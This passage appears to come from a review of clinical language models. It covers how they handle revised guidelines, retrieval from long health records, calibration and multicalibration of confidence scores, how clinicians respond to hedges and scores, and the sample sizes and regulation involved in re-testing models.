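Zeng and colleagues tested whether a model can update a recommendation when it is given the right evidence. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains the 1,709 revisions mentioned earlier, taken from 275 guideline series. For each revision, they gave the model the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, with the year of each, and asked for an updated recommendation. So the model didn't have to find the document, work out which version was newer or read hundreds of pages.

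GPT-5 then judged whether each answer

- recognised the revision, meaning that it reflected the general direction of the change,
- was clinically correct, meaning that it was consistent with the current recommendation, and
- fully incorporated the revision, meaning that it included every clinically important part.

The researchers tested 14 models, including these:

| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
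|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Every model recognised far more revisions than it fully incorporated. The gap was 20 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, and 26 to 37 points for the open models. Larger models in the same family generally did better on all three measures, but the gap barely narrowed, and extra medical training didn't close it either.

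#### Which revisions leave old advice behind

Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B's errors in detail. It kept outdated advice in 5.9% of its answers overall, but the rate depended on the kind of revision:

| Kind of revision | Answers that kept outdated advice |
|---|---|
| Change in the strength or certainty of a recommendation | 10.7% |
| Wider group of eligible patients | 10.6% |
| Narrower group of eligible patients | 9.2% |
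| New recommendation | 3.0% |

These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length of the texts, the similarity of their wording and the years between versions. Old advice also persisted more often after changes to procedures than after new recommendations. This is probably because such revisions keep most of the old sentence, while a new recommendation usually has no earlier version to copy. For example, if "doctors should offer the drug" becomes "doctors may consider the drug", an answer can name the right drug and patients and still be out of date.

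Full replacements were also difficult. Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1%, although there were just 73 in the benchmark.

Outdated advice is only a small part of the problem. About 41% of Qwen3-4B's answers were incomplete, seven times the share that kept outdated advice. Other common errors included leaving out a condition, applying only part of the change and naming the wrong group of patients.

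This may be why prompting had so little effect, since telling a model to prefer the new text doesn't help it include all of it. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B to put the updated evidence ahead of the old recommendation, outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation went from 58.5% to 59.3%, which is within the range of chance.

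#### Is "full incorporation" too strict?

Full incorporation is a demanding standard because an answer that misses one part fails. If a recommendation has five important parts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 77% of the time, which is about GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Longer recommendations were harder to incorporate fully. The instructions also asked for a concise answer, which may have encouraged models to leave out details.

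Two surgeons checked whether the missing details mattered. They judged 300 answers, and the sample deliberately included extra cases of some difficult kinds of revision:

| | Clinically correct | Clinically wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully incorporated | 155 | 1 | 156 |
| Not fully incorporated | 83 | 61 | 144 |

More than half of the incomplete answers were still clinically correct, so the rate of full incorporation understates the models' clinical accuracy. But 61 of the 62 wrong answers were incomplete. Checking whether each answer contained every part of the revision would have caught all but one of the wrong answers, but it would also have flagged 83 clinically correct answers. Clinical correctness is the better measure of potential harm, and GPT-5.6 Sol was clinically wrong on about one revision in twelve even when given the evidence.

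#### Can GPT-5 be trusted as the judge?

On the same 300 answers, GPT-5 agreed with the surgeons' final verdict on full incorporation 85% of the time, and the surgeons had agreed with each other 88% of the time before they discussed their differences. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient, passing 57% of the answers compared with the surgeons' 52%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a second judge, the gap between recognition and full incorporation for Qwen3-4B was almost the same, at 31 points instead of 32.

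GPT-5 also extracted the revisions from the guidelines and verified them. The surgeons worked from the recommendations it had extracted, so their check might not reveal a mistake if it had misread a guideline. The strongest models in the comparison also come from the same developer as both judges. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when it graded clinical responses. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the open models is therefore less certain than the finding that all the models leave things out.

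#### A whole guideline or an excerpt?

Giving a model the full guideline doesn't necessarily work better than giving it only the relevant section. On Bergamaschi and colleagues' 3,200 general scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance 83.1% of the time with no documents, 92.4% with the full guideline and 96.2% with only the relevant section.

In one scenario, a patient had a trapped nerve in the lower back and measurable weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. The model ordered the scan in most runs when given only the relevant section of the guideline, but usually delayed it when given the whole guideline. It delayed the scan because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain lasting less than six weeks.

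The researchers chose the excerpts knowing which section each scenario came from, an advantage a real system wouldn't have. An excerpt can also leave out essential information. For a patient with Crohn's disease and a draining fistula, the model ordered the right tests but missed the antibiotics, which appeared in a different section.

### Clinical search tools in use

US physicians submit more than a million questions a day to OpenEvidence, a clinical tool that uses retrieval. Feng and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in June 2026. The 149 physicians who judged the answers saw them in pairs, without knowing which system had written each one.

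The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude −2, Gemini −2 and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence had its largest lead in source quality, at +39.

This is good evidence that physicians prefer a specialised tool for the questions they ask it, but weaker evidence that its answers are more current. The median judgment took about two minutes, which leaves little time to check whether a guideline has changed. In the main analysis, the physicians didn't see the citations, so they had to judge the sources from the text alone. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. However, independent researchers analysed the results, and OpenEvidence also led on questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark.

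Feng and colleagues cite another study in which general-purpose tools instead outperformed specialised ones. That study had 12 reviewers at one institution and took its questions from a workplace version of ChatGPT. Each tool may do best on the kind of question its own users ask. Testing whether either type of tool is up to date would require questions whose answers have recently changed, as in TempoMed-Bench.

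### Does retrieved text make a wrong answer more confident?

Outdated retrieved text probably makes a model more confident in its wrong answers, but there is little direct evidence of this in medicine. The retrieval experiments above scored the models' answers but did not measure their confidence.

Given how the methods work, an outdated document could turn an uncertain answer into a confidently wrong one. Suppose a model with no documents answers "continue" to the metformin question 60% of the time and "stop" 40% of the time. Its semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, high enough to suggest caution. If the search then adds a textbook page from 2012 and the model wrongly answers "stop" 95% of the time, the entropy falls to 0.20. The current label would reduce the entropy just as much by shifting the model toward "continue", so a reader can't tell from the score which document the model read.

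Experiments support part of this chain. Every Gemini model shifted away from the current answer when given the superseded guidelines, so models can follow outdated text. Anand's experiments on general facts also showed that confidence is an imperfect guide when passages conflict with what a model has learned.

Citations can make readers overconfident too. In Kim and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. For example, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but didn't examine its safety. Llama-3.1-8B's statements were correct 94% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85% when they cited an irrelevant one, but both kinds look equally well supported to a reader who doesn't open the source.

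A hospital can measure the effect of retrieved documents on its own system by asking each question with no document, with the current guideline and with the superseded one. If confidence rises as much with the old guideline as with the new one, the confidence score can't be used to detect an outdated source, and the system has to check each document's date instead. Any correction to the model's confidence also needs refitting with retrieval switched on, because the documents change the probabilities that the correction was based on.

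## Why is it hard to fit answers to an individual patient?

A guideline is written for a type of patient, and a doctor has to work out how it applies to one person. A model that helps with this can use the current guideline and still be wrong, because the evidence may come from patients unlike this one, the relevant fact may be hard to find in the record, or the confidence score may be accurate only on average.

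### Trial results are averages

Suppose 60% of patients in a trial improve on a drug and 50% improve on a placebo. The drug may help 10% of patients and harm nobody. Or it may help the 50% who wouldn't have improved without it, while preventing improvement in another 40% who would have. Both cases produce the same result, and the trial can't distinguish them because each patient gets either the drug or the placebo. Even a model that has learned the trial's results perfectly can't be used to identify which patients benefit based on those results alone.

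A drug can benefit some patients more than others even if it has the same relative effect on everyone. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a fifth but causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients. It lowers a 20% risk of a heart attack by four percentage points, but a 2% risk by only 0.4 points, which is less than the risk of bleeding.

Trials also often exclude people with several diseases, because their other illnesses and drugs make the results harder to interpret. For a man with diabetes, weak kidneys and heart failure, a model may have to combine guidelines that each cover one disease. The model's confidence score doesn't show whether the answer comes from trials of similar patients or from extrapolation.

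The right answer also depends on where the patient lives, because guidelines differ between countries and a hospital may not stock the drug that the local guideline recommends. The model can't account for a drug being unavailable unless someone puts the list of available drugs in its input. About a tenth of the guideline revisions that Zeng and colleagues collected mainly widened or narrowed the group of eligible patients, so a small error about a patient can lead the model to misjudge eligibility under a new rule.

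### Finding the current fact in a long record

Suppose a man's eGFR was 53 in January and 40 in June. In July, a doctor copies the January note into a new one and forgets to change the number. The newest note contains the older result, so a program that relies on the latest note will get his kidney function wrong. The program needs the date of the test as well as the date of the note.

Real records make this kind of problem hard to avoid. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) used 63,878 notes from 68 patients at Stanford Health Care. The median patient had 400 notes, and one had 9,319. An LLM wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting each patient, and 508 questions remained after physicians checked them.

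A typical answer required five facts. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, finding 78% of the facts when the researchers filled its input with the most recent notes. The models rarely made things up, and 99.2% of the statements in a sample of responses matched the record. Omissions may be harder to catch than inventions, because a doctor can check a statement against the chart but has to read the chart to notice what is missing. The 78% is probably somewhat too low, though. The researchers found that comparing each response with a single reference answer underestimates the models' performance, since clinicians can reasonably differ about what to include.

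Tests with shorter records give higher scores. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was 96.4% accurate on the shortest quarter of records and 93.8% on the longest quarter. But even the longest Finnish record had fewer than 27,000 tokens, while 65 of the 68 Stanford patients had more than 50,000. Llama-Poro-2-70B's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the shortest quarter to 6.2% on the longest because the longest records didn't fit in its input.

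#### Questions about time

A model can find the right entries in a patient's record and still get their order wrong. Cui, Unell and colleagues (2025), in *TIMER*, tested models on questions that require evidence from several dates, using records covering about three and a half years on average. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B how a patient's weight had changed over the past year, it described a gain from 2021, although the patient had since lost weight, from 68 kg to 64 kg. In another case, the model reported that a patient's hearing had improved, although the record showed no improvement.

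The researchers then trained Llama on 5,000 questions and answers tied to dates in other patients' records. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 58% to 65%, and the share that were complete rose from 35% to 46%. The same training barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers went from 67% to 69% correct and became no more complete. LLMs wrote both the training and test questions, so some of Llama's improvement may come from learning their style. But Llama also improved on questions written by clinicians, from 47% to 53% correct.

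More than half of those clinicians' questions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline, so a model could do well on them while missing a drug reaction from the middle of the record. Few tests cover reasoning about time. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, compared 20 sources on how to assess clinical reasoning and found only TIMER's benchmark useful for this skill.

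### Calibration on average can hide a badly served group

Suppose a model answers one question about each of 1,000 patients and gives 80% confidence every time:

| Patients | Number | Right answers | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without kidney disease | 800 | 680 | 85% | 80% |
| With kidney disease | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |

A model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be overconfident for some patients. For example, it might report 80% confidence in every answer for patients with kidney disease when only 60% of those answers are right. A clinic that accepts any answer with at least 75% confidence would then accept all of them, including the 40% that are wrong. Platt scaling can't fix this, because it changes every 80% to the same new number whether or not the patient has kidney disease.

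#### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within each of many groups, which may overlap. For every group G on a list and every score v, it requires

$$\big|P(\text{right}\mid \text{score}=v,\ \text{patient in }G)-v\big|\le\alpha$$

where α is the largest gap the hospital will tolerate. A simple procedure gets there in steps:

1. Look for a group and a score where the gap is larger than α.
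2. Move those patients' scores by the size of the gap.
3. Repeat until no such group is left.

Here the procedure would lower the score to 60% for patients with kidney disease and, if α is below 5 points, raise it to 85% for the others. When groups overlap, such as patients with kidney disease and patients over 75, correcting the scores for one can make them less accurate for the other, so the procedure may have to return to a group it has already corrected. On a fixed set of cases it still ends, because correcting a gap g in a share w of the answers lowers the Brier score by wg², and the Brier score can't fall below zero. In this example it falls from 0.160 to 0.150.

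The method needs only scores, marked answers and facts about the patients, so it also works on a closed model. Its main limit is data. A true accuracy of 60% will usually be measured as between 53% and 67% with 200 patients, but between about 39% and 81% with 20. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, more than the number of patients in the example. The method also can't protect a group that nobody listed or whose defining feature isn't in the record.

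#### Why nobody can verify one patient's number

Suppose the man with diabetes is one of the 200 patients with kidney disease. The original model gives his answer 80% confidence, and the corrected model gives it 60%. Both models are calibrated across all 1,000 patients. If his answer is right, that outcome favours the original model by only four to three, the ratio of 80% to 60%, and doesn't show that 80% was the correct figure for him.

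Checking the score on more patients like the one being treated tests it for a group, and someone has to choose the group. The model might be right for 60% of people with kidney disease, 85% of men aged 60 and 70% of people taking metformin, and the patient belongs to all three groups. Adding more characteristics makes the group more like the patient but leaves fewer people in it. When the patient is the only member, the measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%. A hospital can check whether a score has been reliable for a group, but not whether it was right for this patient.

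### Changing an answer when the patient changes

A patient's findings arrive over hours or years, so a model also has to revise its judgment by the right amount as they do. Medical schools test this skill with script concordance questions, in which students rate how a new finding changes a judgment, usually on a five-point scale. For example, a swollen calf makes a clot more likely in a breathless patient.

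*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced the 750-question set that Warner and colleagues later included in their suite. It compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). GPT-4o was the highest-scoring model, at 63.6%. McCoy and colleagues published an expanded, ten-model version in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8%, while DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. Models matched or beat students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

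The scoring gives partial credit, so a score of 67.8% doesn't mean that a third of the judgments were wrong. If six of ten experts choose "slightly more likely", three choose "no change" and one chooses "much more likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. Experts don't get full marks either. On a different test, specialists averaged 76.7, residents 71.2 and students 51.6 (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009, *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*).

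The pattern of answers is better evidence of the models' confidence than the total score. The models chose extreme shifts too often and changed their judgment when the finding should have made no difference. Models trained for reasoning overused the strongest answers. In the example above, "much more likely" is in the right direction but scores only 0.17, so the models probably lost some marks by exaggerating rather than by misunderstanding the medicine. That would help explain why related models do so well at diagnosis. The clinical reference service epocrates describes a study in *Science* in which o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. All of these models are now old, and newer ones could do better.

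#### A model's own earlier estimate

In a hospital, a model's last assessment may be part of the input for its next one. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested how this affects a model's estimates, using records from 2,000 intensive care patients. Qwen3-8B repeatedly estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, using either the current findings alone or those findings and its previous assessment.

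Seeing the previous assessment made 46% of the later estimates less accurate and 30% more accurate, and left 24% unchanged. Part of the added error may come from the estimates rising by 9.5 points on average, since any rise increases the error for a patient who doesn't need a ventilator. The model was also a poor predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.54 whether or not it saw the previous assessment. But error also increased in the seven other models tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion weights.

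A second experiment isolates the cause better because it kept the current findings the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate supplied. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. An earlier estimate could reasonably have some influence if it reflected information that was no longer visible, but the researchers had made this one up.

The model also reacted more strongly to signs that a patient was getting worse than to signs of improvement. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised its estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. Part of this difference arises because a low estimate has little room to fall, but an imbalance remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The model could therefore give too high a risk score to a patient who gets worse and then recovers.

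Neutral findings didn't change Qwen's estimates at all, which seems to conflict with the script concordance results. The neutral findings in that test may be harder to recognise as neutral, because a distracting detail can look relevant to the diagnosis.

#### Pressure from other opinions

A model may also change its answer because others disagree with it. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) separated this from ordinary reconsideration. In the study, 35 models analysed each problem alone, reviewed their own answers, and then revised them after seeing the views of eight other AI systems and a summary of the consensus. The 130 problems covered five fields, including medical diagnosis.

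In a follow-up with 11 models, the researchers reversed the confidence figures in the consensus summary but left the arguments unchanged. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash moved by only 0.2 points, which suggests they relied on the arguments. Mistral Small 3.1's score moved by 11.6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 7.3, which suggests they followed the confidence figures. Larger models weren't consistently better at resisting unjustified pressure.

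The benchmark can't show how often pressure makes a medical answer wrong, because 100 of the problems have no single right answer. A short self-review checklist led models to revise 96% of claims, up from 37%, but it's unlikely that nearly all of them needed revising, so frequent revision isn't necessarily a good sign. A clinic could run a more direct test by telling a model that "most doctors would stop metformin", without adding new findings, and checking whether its answer changes.

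### Where to keep the facts about a patient

Cahoon and colleagues report that a growing number of hospitals let clinicians question an LLM in the record system, for example to find an earlier result or summarise a patient's history. Such an LLM can get facts about the patient from its input, from a memory it searches, or from weights that developers adapted to patient data.

| Place | Deleting a fact | Leakage between patients | How an error persists |
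|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Leave it out next time and delete any logs | Text from one patient stays in the conversation when the doctor moves on to the next | Someone copies the answer into the chart |
| Searchable memory | Delete the entry and every summary made from it | A search returns another patient's note | The same wrong entry keeps coming back |
| Adapted weights | Retrain the model, or discard an adapter used only for that patient | A model trained on many patients repeats one person's details to someone else | The error has no entry that anyone can find and correct |

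Putting the whole record in the input is simple, but many records don't fit and long inputs are expensive. In Cahoon and colleagues' tests, searching by similarity of meaning found at least as many facts as supplying the most recent notes, with 69% fewer tokens. The share of facts found rose most for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, by 18 percentage points. Letting the models run their own searches was no better, and it lowered Claude Opus 4.7's result by eight points compared with supplying the most recent notes.

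The usual similarity score doesn't account for whose record a text comes from. Two patients with diabetes can have nearly identical notes, so the program has to restrict the search to one patient before ranking the notes. Instructing the model not to use other patients' notes is a weaker safeguard because their details are already in its input.

A model's weights are a poor place to store facts that change as often as a blood result. The editing experiments described earlier show that a model can repeat a new fact without using it in its advice, and that an edit can affect answers to similar questions. A separate adapter for each patient would make it easier to delete one patient's data and keep it apart from other patients' data, but the hospital would have to retrain the adapter whenever the chart changed.

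A searchable memory is easier to correct, as long as each entry has a date, a source and the patient's identity. Zeng and Zhang's results suggest that it is better to store measurements in it and make a fresh estimate each time than to save the model's last conclusion. Zeng and Zhang also tried keeping a revision only when objective breathing measurements supported it. This produced fewer but more reliable revisions.

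Suppose a model applies the old creatinine rule and writes "metformin contraindicated" in a summary, and a busy doctor signs it. A newer model trained on the 2016 label may then treat that line as a doctor's decision about this particular man, made for unstated reasons, and advise him to stay off the drug.

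## Can a clinic rely on a model's stated confidence?

A clinic can rely on a model's stated confidence only after testing it on the clinic's own questions, and only until the model, the guidelines or the patients change. Even an accurate confidence score doesn't guarantee better decisions, because readers also have to act on it sensibly. In experiments, signs of uncertainty often make people more cautious but only sometimes make them more accurate.

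### How people judge an answer without a score

Most chatbots show only text, so readers guess how reliable an answer is from the way it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 US adults read a model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. Their estimates distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. Scores taken from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the probabilities contained useful information about errors that the text didn't convey.

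Another 179 people read explanations that varied in wording and length. The wording "I am not sure" lowered their confidence in the answer, as it should. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, since nobody used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The questions covered general subjects and trivia, and the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about.

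### Hedges help most when the answer is probably wrong

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedged AI answers by asking 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the others read answers based on Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

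The last column reweights the results for an AI that is right 90% of the time:

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy with a 90% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 77% |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 83% |
| Some first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 86% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 84% |

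First-person hedges reduced the harm from wrong answers without reducing the benefit of right ones. In the experiment, people without AI did best, at 74%, because the AI was wrong so often. The reweighted figures suggest that a more accurate AI would help, although people might check it less often.

Hedging a correct answer can do harm. An impersonal hedge raised users' accuracy from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. At those rates, the hedge helps on average only if the answer has more than about a 43% chance of being wrong. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 31%. Both thresholds are rough, but they show why hedging every answer is a poor substitute for calibration.

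The wording of a confidence statement also affects whether people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". A developer who turns confidence scores into words therefore needs to test how readers interpret each phrase.

### Showing a number

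Expressing uncertainty in numbers doesn't necessarily work better than expressing it in words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 lay people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants' accuracy was 65.7% with no uncertainty shown, 61.7% with one score for the whole answer, 64.6% with a score for each reasoning step and 64.8% with uncertain words highlighted. None of these differences was statistically significant.

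The displays did change behaviour. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, and showing scores for each step made them click on its sources less often (32% of the time, compared with 56%). The experiment used the model's own scores, which may have been overconfident, so it doesn't show how people would use well-calibrated ones.

The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that tested the effect of telling clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, the information improved diagnosis overall, but performance fell when the AI conveyed high certainty.

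Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a similar pattern among 28 clinicians who used an image classifier to read breast ultrasounds. Confidence scores below 90% made clinicians trust the classifier less, agree with it less often and take longer. According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust, but the increase reported in the results was small and not statistically significant. The results also list a 1.5-point drop in accuracy with high scores as significant and an 8.7-point drop with low scores as not significant. Two entries may have been swapped, so the size of any harm from high scores is unclear.

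Other studies found that clinicians paid little attention to the score. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average trust was 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for low-confidence ones. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw uncertainty scores with every prediction but still agreed with incorrect predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

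A system can also help doctors recognise uncertainty without making their diagnoses much more accurate. Experts who used the model in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* became 10.7% better at recognising uncertain cases, but their diagnostic accuracy didn't improve substantially.

#### Experience protects some readers

A wrong risk estimate can make a trainee's decisions considerably worse. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast imaging cases. Each case included a risk estimate, such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 80%", and a short AI interpretation. The percentage is the estimated chance of disease, not the model's confidence in its answer, but readers can rely too heavily on either.

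| Residents | Right management with a suitable estimate | Right management with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The advanced residents barely changed their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which more experienced readers did much worse. When a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Those radiologists had to interpret real images, and the system had been right on the first ten, which may have made its later errors more persuasive.

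Clinicians can also trust AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong adopted correct AI advice only 10% of the time. A clinic therefore has to measure how often its staff accept correct AI advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice.

#### Citations can act like a confidence score

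Physicians may treat a supporting source as a sign that an answer is reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, read an AI answer with citations and then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

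Their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported the AI's answer:

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The bottom row has few cases, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers had convincing citations. Still, the result is worrying when a model's knowledge is outdated. An answer that the man with a creatinine of 1.5 should stop metformin could come with a genuine label from 2015 that fully supports it. Showing the date of each source, with a warning when a newer version exists, would give the doctor a reason to doubt the answer.

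### When to check the score again

A clinic that has tested a model's confidence score and how its staff use it needs to repeat the test when conditions change. Boie and colleagues call for regular re-evaluation because further tuning can alter a model's calibration.

**A new model version** can be more accurate and still let more errors through. Suppose a clinic has a person review every answer with less than 90% confidence:

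| Per 1,000 questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 850 | 900 |
| Answers with at least 90% confidence | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong answers that skip review | 30 | 72 |

The new version makes 50 fewer errors, but more than twice as many errors reach a doctor without review. The clinic would have to raise its threshold or recalibrate the scores.

**A change in patient mix** can spoil calibration even if the model stays the same. Take the earlier example of a model that always stated 80% confidence but was less accurate for patients with kidney disease. If the clinic opens a kidney service and their share rises from a fifth to half, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 72.5% while the stated confidence stays the same. (Conformal guarantees can lapse for the same reason.)

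When a guideline changes, some of a model's correct answers become wrong, but its stated confidence in them stays the same. A general test can easily miss this, so the clinic needs separate questions about each changed recommendation, including questions about patients who fall between the old and new rules.

#### Outcomes arrive late or not at all

Patients' outcomes often can't settle whether a model's answer was right. If a patient stops metformin on the model's advice, nobody finds out what would have happened had he continued. If he continues and stays well, the advice could still have been unsafe, because lactic acidosis, the danger of continuing, is rare. Cancer may take years to return, and by then the supplier has probably replaced the model.

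If doctors review only low-confidence answers, the clinic learns nothing about errors in the high-confidence ones, so it needs experts to grade a random sample of those against current guidance. Doctors' impressions can't replace this grading. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

### How many cases does a check need?

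The number of graded cases depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an expected accuracy p, a margin of error d and 95% confidence, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.03^2} \approx 544$$

A clinic needs about 544 cases to estimate an accuracy near 85% to within three percentage points. With 100 cases, the margin is seven points. For example, *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that physicians' accuracy on 90 questions was 85.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79.4% to 91.7%.

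Each specialty needs its own sample, because a good result in dermatology is weak evidence of a good result in cardiology. Twenty specialties would need about 10,900 cases. At ten minutes per case, one expert would spend about 91 hours grading a single specialty and more than 1,800 hours grading all twenty. A specialty that gets ten questions a week would need about a year to collect its cases.

Even 544 cases give only one accuracy figure. To check calibration with the same precision, the clinic needs a similar number of cases at each confidence level it relies on, though fewer at levels where accuracy is higher. To show with 95% statistical confidence that fewer than 1% of the answers that skip review are wrong, the clinic would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

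Comparing two versions of a model takes fewer cases if both are tested on the same ones. With separate samples of 544 questions, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about four percentage points. If both versions answer the same 544 questions, and exactly one version is right on 6% of them, the margin falls to about two points.

### What regulators require when a model changes

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer can avoid some of these reviews by describing planned changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of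 the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The EU also has rules for significant changes to certified medical devices. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires a new conformity assessment when a supplier substantially modifies a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning after release, it exempts changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment. The act requires human oversight and a declaration of the system's accuracy too, but its requirements for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect for medical devices in late 2026.

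Neither section 515C nor the AI Act specifically requires evidence of calibration. A regulator could ask for it when a device displays a confidence score, and a manufacturer could write a calibration limit into its change plan. These device rules depend on the product's intended purpose, so they may not cover a general chatbot that a doctor chooses to consult. In that case, the clinic may be the only one checking the chatbot's confidence scores.

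### Frequent updates or thorough tests?

A clinic needs frequent updates to keep answers current, but each update can invalidate the last test. If a full test takes 12 weeks and the supplier releases a new version every eight weeks, the clinic will have to use either untested versions or outdated ones.

Suppose the clinic handles 1,000 questions a week and a guideline revision makes ten of the old version's confident answers wrong. The old version then lets through 40 errors a week instead of 30, which is still fewer than the 72 let through by the new version in the table. But if the new version would let through only 20, waiting 12 weeks for the full test would allow 240 avoidable errors. The clinic needs at least a quick test to tell which case applies.

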